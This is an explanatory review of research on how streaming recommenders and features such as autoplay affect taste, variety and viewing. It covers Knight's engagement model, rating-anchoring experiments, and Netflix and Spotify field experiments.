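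Knight's model, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026 as "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste", builds on what the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy called consumption capital, the idea that people enjoy something more as they experience more of it. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight objects that this has a limit, as anyone who has heard a favourite song too often knows. In his model, enjoyment rises with familiarity, peaks and then falls.

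Engagement therefore becomes hard to interpret, because it may reflect how good a style of music is or how well people have learned to listen to it. People may ignore a style, for example, just because they haven't heard enough of it yet.

In a small invented version, a listener's enjoyment of any style goes through the values 3, 5, 8, 6 and 4 as she gets used to it, moving one step for each month of listening. If she stops listening to a style that is past its peak, her enjoyment of it moves one step back towards the peak each month. Folk is at its peak of 8, and jazz, which she barely knows, is at 3. One service plays her the style she would enjoy most each month. Another plays jazz for two months and then alternates between the two styles.

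| Month | Best choice each month | Total so far | Jazz twice, then alternating | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (folk) | 8 | 3 (jazz) | 3 |
| 2 | 6 (folk) | 14 | 5 (jazz) | 8 |
| 3 | 4 (folk) | 18 | 8 (folk) | 16 |
| 4 | 4 (folk) | 22 | 8 (jazz) | 24 |
| 8 | 4 (folk) | 38 | 8 (jazz) | 56 |

Each month, the service that always plays folk correctly picks the music she would enjoy more that month, even after folk has gone stale. If the company compares the two services after three months, folk is ahead by 18 to 16, but a month later it has fallen behind for good. Knight calls this problem myopia, and notes that platforms usually run tests for weeks or months while tastes develop over years.

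In Knight's other mechanism, a service misunderstands what causes engagement. It may treat engagement as a sign of fixed quality and overlook how its own past recommendations affected people's familiarity with a style. Its predictions can then become extremely accurate, as long as it doesn't change its behavior. Knight describes the algorithm as "talking to itself". Economists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium.

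Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that Knight proved a service making this mistake eventually stops trying anything new. The service can also get stuck in what he calls straddling, where it plays a good item until people are sick of it, plays a poor one just often enough to confirm that it is poor, and never detects that a rest would make the good one enjoyable again. Knight checked his mathematics with simulations of 1,000 trials each.

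In these simulations, moderate error in the predictions made listeners better off in the long run. In the invented example, if the service that always plays folk played jazz by mistake for two months, jazz would reach its peak while folk recovered. The service would then alternate between them without further mistakes. The benefit was greater with three or more items to choose from. Too much error made things worse, because the service's predictions no longer matched what people liked.

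*Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) points out that a company could introduce variety on purpose, so Knight's result does not mean that services should predict badly. Knight recommends running longer tests, tracking how familiar people are with each style, and trying more unfamiliar material than seems worthwhile at the time.

Other recent models give reason for caution about noise and novelty. Haupt (2025) studied services that measure taste imprecisely in a market with a majority and a minority. When the errors were symmetric, recommendations became more concentrated and users' welfare more unequal. In an extreme case, 70 people want pop, 30 want jazz, and the service misreads each person's taste 40 per cent of the time. Of the 46 people it identifies as jazz fans, 28 want pop. Pop is therefore the better guess for everyone, and only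 the jazz fans get recommendations they don't want. Errors help in Knight's model because they give people a chance to acquire a taste, but they have no such benefit when tastes are fixed, as in this example.

*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) adds that people differ in how much novelty benefits them. Showing more unfamiliar content may harm some users without changing the service's overall figures.

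Knight's best-known example also supports human curators less than it seems to. He imagines an algorithm in 1978 that tests early hip-hop on disco and funk listeners and drops it after little engagement. But he also says that radio stations, which people ran, largely avoided hip-hop for years. It had started at parties in the Bronx, where no station or algorithm decided what people heard. The harm a cautious service does therefore depends on where else people can come across new music. In *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, Di Matteo and Sacco (2026) likewise consider institutions and social expectations as well as algorithms when they ask why some national music markets stay diverse and others become formulaic.

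### Which assumptions researchers have checked on people

Knight's study had no human participants, and Carroll and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Evans, and Chaney and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated users. Their results follow from their assumptions. Researchers have tested some related assumptions and predictions in real people, mostly over short periods.

Some evidence suggests that people tire of what they like. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a paper on music listening, describes research on radio playlists and other records of repeated use. People took up something new, returned to it for a while, then grew tired of it and dropped it.

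*Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), an experiment with articles, supports Knight's assumption that unfamiliar material does badly at first. In every group, people preferred to click on articles that were less diverse and repeated what they had already seen. But algorithmic selection was associated with higher odds of engaging with novel articles than social cues were. This is a reason to doubt that other people are better guides to new things, which Knight implies when he praises the friend who insists on an unlikely film.

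Novelty doesn't always reduce engagement, even in a short test. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (Tuzhilin, 2026) describes a recommender that favours items likely to make people curious. In a large experiment on an Asian video platform, it increased clicks, views and time spent compared with the platform's existing system. According to Salvador, Spotify reported that a new podcast recommender increased discovery of new shows by up to 14.3 per cent. These companies had a commercial reason to at least partly break the loop that Knight describes. Neither result shows whether users were more satisfied years later.

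Evidence from outside entertainment is less direct. In *Ranking for Engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) model how social media rankings and users' behaviour influence each other. They found the model's predictions about misinformation and polarisation consistent with American and Italian survey data from around the time Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, but other events at the time could have contributed to the survey results.

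Researchers can use language models as a cheap substitute for human participants. *Temperature Zero for Culture* (Leek, 2026), a newsletter essay on why shops, songs and films are becoming more alike, draws partly on AI personas. Netflix's engineers found that off-the-shelf language models recommended globally popular titles too often, so such personas may exaggerate sameness. Researchers would also need to show that a persona tires of a song, or acquires a taste for one, as a person does.

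Knight predicts that services aiming at short-term engagement will narrow what they recommend and bore people sooner than human editors would. Researchers could test this by giving some listeners algorithmic playlists and others playlists made by people, then recording how quickly each group tired of a style. A full cycle of taste might take years, and most companies are unwilling to run a test that long. The test that distinguishes Nadia from Omar would be quicker. A service could give a random group of users an unpersonalised page for a few weeks and see whether their choices returned to what they had been when they joined.

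## Experiments with recruited participants: displayed predictions and automatic play

Simulated users change their tastes because a programmer wrote a rule that makes them. To find out whether real people's tastes change, researchers have to recruit participants and vary what they see. Several experiments altered the predicted rating shown beside a programme, a joke or a song. In another, Netflix members turned off autoplay. These experiments were small and short, but the researchers knew exactly what they had changed, which nobody can know from an ordinary viewing record.

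### Ratings that drift towards a false prediction

Some services display a prediction of how much the user will like a title. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues tested whether seeing the prediction influences the user's opinion. They asked people to rate films a second time. Those who saw no prediction mostly repeated their first rating. Others saw a false prediction, which was their own earlier rating raised or lowered by one point, and tended to shift their second rating in the same direction. Users could also detect systems that manipulated predictions, which probably limits how much a company could influence opinions this way.

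These people were remembering films they had seen some time before, so the number may have filled a gap in their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues avoided this problem in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013) by having people watch something during the experiment. The detailed figures below come from the proceedings of a workshop where they had presented their three experiments (Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, eds., 2011).

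In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from one to five stars. The researchers showed most of them a made-up prediction of their rating, either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, and said it came from a recommender system. Some people saw the prediction before the episode and some only afterwards. Others saw it beforehand with a warning that the system was in early development and its prediction was tentative. The 29 people who saw no prediction gave the episode an average of 3.22 stars.

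| When people saw the prediction | Average rating if told 4.5 | Average rating if told 1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before, with the warning | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

Seeing the number only after the episode cannot have changed how much people enjoyed watching it. Yet their ratings differed by 0.55 stars, compared with 0.70 for people who saw the number first, and chance could easily explain that gap. The number therefore probably influenced people when they were deciding what rating to give. This is a smaller effect than a change in taste, since someone who gives 3.5 stars instead of 2.8 may be no keener to watch the next episode. People were not just copying the number either, because the warning shrank the difference so much that chance could explain what was left.

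For the second experiment, Adomavicius and colleagues built a real recommender from the first group's ratings of 105 programmes. Each of 197 new participants then watched a programme they had not seen before, for which the system predicted a middling rating. One group saw the real prediction, a second saw it raised by 1.5 stars, a third saw it lowered by the same amount, and a fourth saw no prediction. On average, people who saw the raised prediction rated their programme 0.40 stars above the real prediction, while those who saw the lowered one rated theirs 0.12 stars below it. As in the first experiment, participants' demographic details did not explain the result.

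Showing people an accurate prediction barely changed their ratings. People who saw it rated the programme 0.13 stars above the prediction on average, and people who saw nothing rated it 0.14 above. An accurate prediction could still have pulled high and low ratings towards it without changing the average, but the ratings were about equally spread out in both groups. So in this experiment the influence came from the error in the prediction, and a service that displayed accurate predictions would have had little effect on people's ratings.

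In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes, then 40 more that came with predictions. The researchers had altered 30 of those predictions by between half a star and a star and a half. On average, ratings moved by 0.35 stars for every star of alteration. In the television experiments they had moved by only about 0.2, perhaps because someone who has just watched 20 minutes of a programme has more information to judge it by than someone who has just read a joke. The correlation between alteration and rating averaged 0.37 but varied widely between participants, from −0.27 to 0.87, so a few people ignored the alterations or moved slightly in the opposite direction.

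Even if a displayed prediction changes only the rating a viewer reports, it can mislead a service that learns from ratings. Suppose the service shows a prediction of 4 stars for a film that a viewer would otherwise rate 3. If her rating moves as the joke ratings did, she gives it 3.35. The service records an error of 0.65 stars instead of 1, so it looks more accurate than it is. It then uses 3.35 as evidence of her taste and, like Nadia's service, misreads a preference that may not have changed.

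In later experiments with jokes, described in Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game*, showing the prediction as a precise number or percentage made the bias stronger, while showing it as stars without a percentage, or as a thumbs up or down, made it considerably weaker. One reason is that people who see a prediction in stars and then rate in stars can simply repeat the number. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that this match between the scales explains only part of the bias.

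These findings apply only loosely to a home page. A row called "Top Picks for You" implies that the member will like its titles but doesn't show a number for how much. The row influences members mainly through which titles it contains, and the participants in these experiments did not choose from a page.

### A higher price for the same song

Ratings are free to give, so people may not think hard about them. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, the same researchers asked people what they would pay for digital songs. In their MIT Sloan Management Review article, *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems* (reposted by The Lowdown Blog, 2018), the researchers report that 169 college students took part across three experiments.

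In the first experiment, students saw songs rated from one to five stars and believed that a system had calculated the ratings from their past preferences. The researchers had actually generated them at random. Students offered to pay more for songs with higher ratings, even after the researchers accounted for their preferences and demographics. Each extra star raised the offer by 10 to 15 per cent, according to the Carlson School of Management's page about Shawn Curley, one of the researchers.

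Students in that experiment could listen to a sample but did not have to, so some may have relied on the rating because they had not heard the song. To rule this out, the researchers required everyone in the third experiment to listen to a sample immediately before naming a price, and the ratings still affected their offers. In the second experiment, the researchers added errors to a real system's recommendations and got similar results.

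Compared with the ratings, the price experiments are better evidence that a displayed prediction affects decisions as well as survey answers. But they measured only how much people valued something the researchers presented to them. Nobody tested whether a student who offered more for a folk song later listened to more folk, which is the kind of change Carroll and colleagues simulated.

### When people do the opposite

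The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel their freedom is threatened become motivated to restore it, a state he called reactance. In *Reactance to Recommendations*, Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) tested whether unwanted advice can cause reactance, using four pencil-and-paper experiments with students at the University of Pennsylvania.

The first 130 students read about four recipes for a granola bar. Recipe C tasted better than recipe B and had fewer calories, so nobody had a good reason to prefer B. Recipe A had fewer calories than C but tasted worse, which made it a sensible alternative. Each student then read a recommendation for or against B or C and chose a recipe.

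When a health magazine recommended C, 71 per cent of students chose it, compared with 93 per cent when the magazine recommended against it. The second group also found the decision much harder and were much less satisfied with it. Advice against C from an unknown shopper in a taste test had no such effect, and 59 per cent chose C. The groups had only about 16 people each, so the percentages are rough, and there was no group without a recommendation.

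The second experiment supports the idea that people were defending their freedom. Fitzsimons and Lehmann told some students that they might receive the bar they chose, and others that they might receive one picked at random. After the magazine advised against bar C, 95 per cent of the first group chose it, compared with 44 per cent of the second. The first group was also more confident of having chosen correctly, although they had found the choice harder.

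Responses to the advice also depended on personality. In the third experiment, students filled in a questionnaire with statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". After advice against C, 79 per cent of the more resistant half chose it, compared with 36 per cent of the less resistant half. In a fourth experiment, about small cars, the figures were 92 and about 52 per cent. The same recommendation can therefore push one person towards an option and another away from it, and an average over both would not show this difference.

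Viewers in the sitcom experiment moved towards a prediction, even when they had already seen the episode, while many of these students moved away from one. So the difference cannot depend only on whether people had a chance to form an opinion first. The magazine told students to give up the bar they probably wanted, just as they were about to choose, whereas a number beside a sitcom contains no instruction.

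Home-page recommenders seldom do that, and they usually make their selection before the viewer has settled on anything. Fitzsimons and Lehmann doubted that their results would hold for advice that arrives before or while a preference forms. Fitzsimons had earlier found that shoppers resented finding their favourite item out of stock, and became 53 per cent more likely to switch stores on their next visit. The crime-drama viewer described earlier sees no sign that anything is missing from her page. Reactance probably protects people much better against clumsy recommendations than against a narrow selection they enjoy.

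Brehm also thought that people could resist an instruction to do what they already wanted. In his example, Mr Smith often plays golf on Sundays. One Sunday, Mrs Smith tells him that he has to play, and pottering in his workshop becomes more attractive. If Brehm was right, a service that starts the episode a viewer was about to choose could still leave her feeling less in control. That remains a conjecture, since Fitzsimons and Lehmann tested advice that went against people's likely preferences.

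### Turning off autoplay on Netflix

In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues randomly assigned American Netflix users between June and August 2023 either to turn autoplay off, so that they had to decide whether to keep watching, or to leave it on. Each group ended up with 38 people.

The researchers wanted regular viewers who had never changed the setting. Participants had to watch Netflix at least three times a week and have used their current account for six months. Of 1,203 people who completed a screening survey, 262 qualified. The researchers invited 92 of them, and 78 finished. They excluded two who had misreported how long they had used their accounts, which left 76.

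A browser extension recorded whether autoplay stayed on or off. The setting applies to the whole account, so it also affected televisions, which 92 per cent of participants used. After 10 days, participants asked Netflix for a copy of their personal data, as privacy laws allow, and gave the researchers their viewing histories. Some people took longer over the paperwork, so the study period varied from 10 to 17 days. The histories also covered the previous six months, when participants had watched about 50 minutes a day.

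The researchers counted programmes less than ten minutes apart as one session. They compared how each group's viewing had changed from the earlier months.

| Measure | Average before the study | Effect of turning autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | About 50 minutes | 21.0 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 55.9 minutes | 17.6 minutes less |
| Gap between programmes in a session | About 1 minute | 24.4 seconds more |
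| Time between sessions | About 18 hours | No clear change |

Both groups watched more during the study than before it, probably because taking part made them think about Netflix, but the increase was 21 minutes smaller in the group without autoplay. The 21 minutes is therefore not a drop from that group's earlier viewing. Sessions did become shorter with autoplay off and stayed about the same length with it on.

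Sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter probably because viewers sometimes used the pause between episodes to stop. The extra 24 seconds between episodes can't by itself explain the difference. If people skipped one 44-minute episode in two sessions out of five, for instance, the average session would be 17.6 minutes shorter. One participant reported that having to press a button made it obvious that this was the third episode. Another often didn't bother to start the next episode if they were up and cleaning.

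### How far to trust the 21 minutes

Random assignment and recorded viewing make this much better evidence than asking people whether autoplay keeps them watching. Still, participants knew which group they were in because they had set autoplay themselves. The researchers avoided the word "autoplay" in the first questionnaire, but participants who had just turned the feature off for a study about Netflix could guess what was being tested. That guess could have led them to watch less. The comparison group corrects for the general effect of taking part in a study, but not for the effect of this guess.

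The researchers also excluded some participants who did not turn autoplay off when asked. If those people were especially attached to autoplay, the remaining group may have found it easier than average to stop watching.

To test whether the change could be due to chance, the researchers compared it with the same two groups' ordinary variation over the previous six months, which they divided into 164 overlapping periods, each as long as the participant's time in the study. By this test, a difference in session length as large as the one they found had a probability of 1.3 per cent. But two 11-day periods that start a day apart share ten of their days, so the 164 periods contain much less information than 164 separate ones would. The test also measures only how much these people's viewing normally varied over time, not how differently another 38 people might have reacted. The direction of the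 effect is plausible and fits what participants described, but its size could be quite different for Netflix members in general.

Ten days is also a short time. The effect of losing autoplay could shrink if people notice every pause at first but then get used to reaching for the remote, or grow if they get into the habit of stopping after one episode.

Finally, Netflix's records show what played but not whether anyone was watching. Several participants used Netflix to fall asleep, and others had it on while gaming or crocheting. Some of the 21 minutes may therefore be episodes that would have played while the viewer was asleep or out of the room. In that case, turning autoplay off would have reduced recorded viewing without taking away anything people enjoyed or giving them much of a decision to make.

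### Who starts the next episode, and who picks it

Series made up about 86 per cent of the participants' viewing time, so autoplay mostly continued something they had already chosen. The experiment therefore hardly tests the prediction of taste. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Netflix's researchers looked only at first plays so that continued series would not distort their measure of how much members relied on recommendations.

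Schaffner and colleagues found that in 60 per cent of cases where participants started a title they had not watched before, they had already seen a trailer, clip or other promotion for it. The researchers describe promotions as a major gateway to longer viewing. But Netflix plays previews as members browse, and people linger on titles that already interest them, so participants might have started many of the same titles without a preview. To measure the effect of previews, researchers would have to turn those off for a random group as well.

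*WatchLens* (2026) presents a platform for experiments on how people choose the next video. In a case study, 30 university students used it for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The rule for suggesting the next video favoured similar videos for two days and variety for the other two, while the home feed, the collection of videos and the layout stayed the same. Half the students started with each rule, so that tiredness or growing familiarity would not favour either. The researchers recorded which videos students selected, how they moved from one to the next and how long they stayed. This kind of design lets researchers change the prediction while viewers still press play themselves, which is roughly the reverse of the autoplay experiment. Researchers still could not tell from behaviour alone whether students felt that a suggested video was their own choice. They would also have to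 ask the students or use one of the indirect laboratory measures of agency.

### Watching less and choosing more freely

Schaffner and colleagues conclude that turning off autoplay helped people make decisions "that better aligned with their viewing goals", but their data do not establish this because a viewing history does not record what the viewer had planned. The pause between episodes helped anyone who had meant to stop after one, but it hindered anyone who had wanted to watch three and stopped after two because starting the next one took effort.

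Before the experiment, 95 per cent of participants agreed that they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84 per cent thought they watched a reasonable amount, though only about one in six kept track of how many episodes they watched. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, by contrast, respondents mostly said that autoplay reduced their control. The difference may be due to the service, or to the question, since the Netflix participants were rating their viewing in general rather than autoplay.

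The participants felt in control, yet a single setting changed how much they watched, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a default has no effect. Their feeling of control was not necessarily an illusion, because a person can be in control and still respond to convenience, as people do when they eat more fruit because it is already washed.

Everyone in the study had autoplay on and had never turned it off, yet 62 per cent disagreed with statements in favour of content playing automatically. Of the 38 people who tried Netflix without it, about half planned to turn it back on, about a third planned to leave it off, and the rest were undecided. Many who wanted it back valued the convenience. One did not want to leave "my comfortable bed" to find the remote, and another was happy to stop an episode in the middle. Others simply wanted things as they were before.

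These answers suggest that some users had never deliberately chosen the original setting. The person in the comfortable bed has now tried autoplay both on and off, so letting Netflix start the next episode is a deliberate decision of the kind Sunstein defends. Other users' plans to leave autoplay off are weaker evidence of a deliberate choice, because they may not have kept to those plans and because leaving it off by then took no effort.

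A fairer test of what people want would make continuing and stopping equally easy. After each episode, viewers would have to press one button to play another or a second button to stop. Researchers could ask everyone at the start of the evening how much they hoped to watch, then compare this group with one that had autoplay and one that didn't. If the two-button group came closest to its plans, both of the usual arrangements would be making it harder for people to watch the amount they intended.

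Schaffner and colleagues propose the simpler change of letting viewers decide in advance how many episodes will play before autoplay stops. Someone who wants two episodes while cooking could have exactly two without touching the remote. Viewers could also lengthen the five-second countdown, which Schaffner told the University of Chicago is "hardly enough time" to reconsider why they had opened Netflix. Either change would keep most of the convenience and give viewers back the decision about when to stop, and neither would require Netflix to make less accurate predictions of viewers' tastes.

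## Experiments run on live platforms

The autoplay experiment had 76 participants. Netflix can change the home page for millions of members at once and record what each of them plays, so its experiments can detect effects that a university study would miss. These experiments can also help examine the most quoted figure on the power of recommendations, which is that they account for about 80 per cent of viewing on Netflix.

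### Where the 80 per cent comes from

In a 2015 paper, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that Netflix's recommender system "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed" and that the other 20 per cent came from search. They gave the figure in a passage about search and did not explain there how Netflix had calculated it. Filmmaker Magazine repeated it in 2016 as an "impressive statistic". In November 2026 Netflix's researchers wrote in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that the recommender "drives" about 80 per cent of the 97 billion hours that members watched in the first half of the year, citing the 2015 paper for the percentage.

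Netflix could measure the share again. For the same study, it sorted the first play of each session by where the play came from, but the researchers published only how the shares changed during an experiment. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate of 60 per cent from 2008, but the true figure may have changed a good deal in eleven years.

"Drives" is also a stronger claim than "influences". In 2015, two-thirds of members' viewing hours went to titles they found on the home page, which included the "Continue Watching" row. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt divided all viewing between the recommender and search, so a member who resumed a series from that row presumably counted as influenced by the recommender, even if she had already decided to watch the next episode.

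Suppose a Netflix member watches 100 hours, 20 of them after a search and 80 from screens that the recommender arranges. For 40 of those 80 hours, she continues series she would have resumed from any page. For another 15, she watches films she already meant to watch and would have searched for. Without the recommendations, she would have spent 20 of the remaining 25 hours on other Netflix titles and 5 away from Netflix. The recommender therefore influenced 80 hours, but it changed what she watched in only 25 and added 5 hours to her viewing. Only those changes are effects of the recommendations, and to measure them Netflix would have to know what she would have done with a different page.

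### Netflix's estimate of viewing under other recommenders

Zielnicki and colleagues tried to work this out in a study they revised in June 2026. They modeled how members choose, using 35 days of records from about two million American members in early 2025.

For each member and day, the model estimates how likely she is to play each of about 7,000 titles, or nothing. A title's score mainly combines how well it suits her, judged from everything she has watched so far, with a bonus for being recommended. The bonus depends on the title and on whether it fills the billboard or appears further down the page. The higher a title's score relative to the alternatives, including not watching, the more likely she is to play it.

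Netflix normally recommends titles to people who are likely to enjoy them, so researchers cannot separate taste from the bonus of being recommended by looking at plays alone. But the recommender also varies some of its picks at random to learn. Two members with nearly identical records can therefore see different pages, and the researchers attribute the difference in what they play to the bonus. This works only if the two pages do not differ systematically in anything else that affects viewing, once the model has accounted for all the information available to the recommender.

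To check the model, Netflix ran a five-week randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million members each. In each group, it replaced some recommendations with titles from one category, such as unscripted shows. The researchers then tracked where the plays went. If a drama lost 100 plays because it was recommended to fewer people, and 30 of those plays went to a dating show, the diversion to the dating show was 30 per cent. The diversions the model predicted had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones.

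The model passed this test, so it could be used to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender. In the table, concentration is the sum of each title's squared share of plays. It is 0.5 when two titles each get half the plays and 0.125 when eight titles each get an eighth.

| Replacement | Chance that a member plays anything on a given day | Concentration of plays across titles |
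|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |

A member who now watches something on 60 days out of 100 would do so on about 50 with random titles, 53 with popular ones and 58 with matrix factorization, the method behind the Netflix Prize. So if the model is roughly right, anyone who takes the 80 per cent figure to mean that Netflix would lose most of its viewing without good recommendations is badly wrong. (The comparison is loose, because one figure counts hours and the other counts days with a play.)

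Netflix did not run any of the three replacements, which are far bigger changes than those in the five-week check. The changes in that check were about as large as the ones in Netflix's routine tests. Zielnicki and colleagues think the losses are probably underestimates, because the bonus reflects the trust members have built up in the present system, and they would trust a random page less. However, the simulation used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorization, so a well-made one might lose less than 4 per cent. A page of random titles also still puts suggestions in front of the member and keeps the "Continue Watching" row where it was, so it is not the same as having no recommendations.

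In the second column of results, members as a group would concentrate on far fewer titles than they do now if everyone saw the same list of hits or if Netflix used matrix factorization. Random picks would spread their viewing only slightly more widely. These results go against the common fear that recommenders push viewers toward the same titles, though Guy Aridor, who worked on both Netflix studies, told Kellogg Insight that recommenders from ten years ago may well have done so.

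### Why a recommended title gets played

Showing a title to members can increase plays of that title much more than it increases total viewing, because members may play it instead of another title. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that showing a title to an average member triples the chance that she plays it.

Netflix recommends titles to members who are already more likely than average to watch them. The researchers therefore compared members who were recommended a title with average members who were not, and divided the difference in their chances of playing it into three parts. Prior taste accounted for 51.3 per cent of the difference. Exposure, the effect of showing the title to anyone at all, accounted for 6.8 per cent. Targeting, the extra effect of showing it to the people most influenced by the recommendation, accounted for the remaining 41.9 per cent.

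These invented numbers reproduce the split for one title. They show how many out of every 10,000 members would play it.

| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average members | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Members whom Netflix picks | 161 | 304 | 143 |

The gap to explain is 304 − 10 = 294. Prior taste accounts for 161 − 10 = 151 of it, or 51 per cent, and exposure accounts for 20, or 7 per cent. Targeting accounts for the other 143 − 20 = 123, or 42 per cent, which is the extra rise among the members Netflix picks.

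Of the 304 people who play the title after seeing it recommended, 161 would have played it anyway. A company that credited the recommendation with all 304 plays would report more than twice its actual effect.

For a given title and position, the model adds the same bonus for every member, so the 42 per cent cannot show whether Netflix finds the people who are easiest to sway. In the model, members who like a title respond more only because they were already more likely to play it. If a recommendation doubles the odds, a chance of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 2 in 1,000, while a chance of 1 in 10 becomes about 18 in 100. The researchers would need a bonus that varied from person to person to find out whether some members are easier to sway, as some of Fitzsimons and Lehmann's students were more resistant.

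Targeting matters most for moderately popular titles. Hits appeal to nearly everyone, and the most obscure titles may be too niche for the software to find their audience. In between are titles that a sizeable group would enjoy but might never come across. Recommending these titles can help viewers discover new interests, and it is also where Netflix has the most influence over what people watch. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about whether members are better off, since the bonus could reflect useful information about a title or only its visibility.

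### Sixty days with a frozen recommender

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* reports a holdback experiment that does not depend on a model of choice. From February to April 2025, Netflix randomly divided 8,559,252 subscribers into two groups. For 60 days, one group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every update Netflix released. The table compares the updated group with the frozen one.

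| Measure | Difference in the updated group |
|---|---|
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Number of different titles played | +1.2% |
| Share of first plays that came from recommendations | +0.5% |
| Concentration of recommendations across titles | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays across titles | −1.2% |

For someone who watches 50 minutes a day, 0.37 per cent is about 11 seconds. The gap between this and the 21 minutes in the autoplay experiment doesn't show that autoplay matters more than recommendation, because the experiments made different kinds of changes. Schaffner and colleagues switched autoplay off, whereas everyone in the Netflix experiment had personalised recommendations throughout, and the groups differed only by two months of routine engineering updates. Netflix had also tested each update separately before, looking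 for improvements, so it would have been surprising if the updates together had lowered engagement.

The drop in concentration came from a shift away from the most popular 5 per cent of titles towards the next 45 per cent. The least popular half barely gained. The researchers attribute this to recommenders falling back on hits when they cannot identify what a member would prefer. In a hypothetical group of 100 members, 50 would most enjoy a hit, 35 a moderately popular series and 15 something obscure. An older system correctly identifies 20 of the 35 and 2 of the 15, and recommends the hit to the other 78. A better one identifies 25 and 3, so it recommends the hit to only 72. Under the older system, some of the six members who make up the difference would have watched nothing that evening.

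Critics predict that people look elsewhere less as recommendations improve. The most direct evidence on this from a streaming service is the 0.5 per cent rise in the share of first plays that came from recommendations. The rise is relative, so a share of 60 per cent would have become 60.3 per cent. If every two months of engineering had the same effect, that share would reach about 70 per cent in five years, though the gains might not continue. The share can also rise without anyone searching less, because members made some extra plays, which may have come from the home page. The researchers did not report whether the number of searches fell.

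Concentration can fall even when each member's viewing becomes less varied. Suppose four viewers each watch the same two hits, a comedy and a thriller. Concentration is 0.5. A better recommender then gives the first viewer two little-known comedies, the second two thrillers, the third two documentaries and the fourth two romances. Eight titles now have one play each and concentration falls to 0.125, but every viewer has gone from two genres to one. In the Netflix experiment, members played 1.2 per cent more titles each, which rules out the simplest kind of narrowing, where people watch fewer titles. The experiment does not show whether the additional titles were like the ones they already watched.

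The researchers also asked whether the titles suited people better. They counted how many titles members watched for at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes on the first day, or to the end if the title was shorter. Members in the updated group watched 1.3 per cent more titles to each of these marks and gave 0.57 per cent more thumbs-up ratings. But they also started more titles, and the share of those that they watched for 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share they gave a thumbs-up. The shares for 15 and 45 minutes did not clearly change.

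One explanation is that better recommendations persuaded people to try additional titles they were less sure about. This is consistent with the finding that, in both groups, members' later picks generally suited them less well than their first ones. When the researchers tried to adjust for the additional plays, they could not tell whether the match had improved or worsened. An update can therefore raise every engagement figure Netflix publishes without making the typical title a member starts a better match.

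All six researchers worked for Netflix, and five of them had also worked on the study by Zielnicki and colleagues, so the experiment is not an independent check on the model. Still, they published the falls in match quality along with the gains. The experiment was large and randomized, so it is strong evidence about how Netflix's updates affected viewing. The researchers asked members only for the usual thumbs ratings, so it provides almost no evidence about whether people endorsed the extra viewing.

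### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

Spotify has tested how personalised recommendations affect variety for each listener. Holtz and colleagues, most of whom worked there, analysed an experiment on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries over two weeks in spring 2019. None of the users had played a podcast on Spotify before. All of them saw ten podcasts on a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home page. For one group, software chose the ten based mainly on each user's music listening. Users in the other group saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their age group, gender and country.

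Personalisation raised the number of podcasts played by 28.9 per cent, from about 77 to 99 per 1,000 users. The increase came from more people trying a podcast. People who would have tried one regardless played slightly fewer when their shelf was personalised.

The researchers measured variety using Shannon entropy, which is zero for someone who listens to only one category, 0.69 for someone who divides their listening equally between two, and 1.39 for an equal division among four. Among users who played any podcast, average entropy was 11.5 per cent lower in the personalised group. Some of this gap could have come from new listeners whom personalisation brought in, since they might have had narrow interests to begin with. So the researchers separately estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found that their variety fell too. As with the four viewers above,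 individual variety fell while differences between users grew, here by 6 per cent.

The effect extended to parts of the app that Spotify had not changed. Plays from outside the home page, such as through search or the user's own library, rose by 10.5 per cent in the personalised group, and their variety was 3.3 per cent lower. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may affect what people later look for on their own. If so, this would be a sign of preference shift outside the laboratory. But the shelf disappeared as soon as a user had played or followed a podcast, so someone who enjoyed a recommended show may just have gone to the library for the next episode.

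Other experiments do not all agree. Holtz and colleagues describe a trial on a news site by Claussen, Peukert and Sen, in which personalisation narrowed what each reader chose, even in sections that were not personalised. In a trial by Lee and Hosanagar that measured sales, a recommender maintained or increased the variety of each customer's purchases, while customers as a group concentrated on fewer products. Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict to different algorithms, settings and measures of variety. The Spotify result also depends partly on the comparison group, because ten popular podcasts probably cover more subjects than ten picked for one person.

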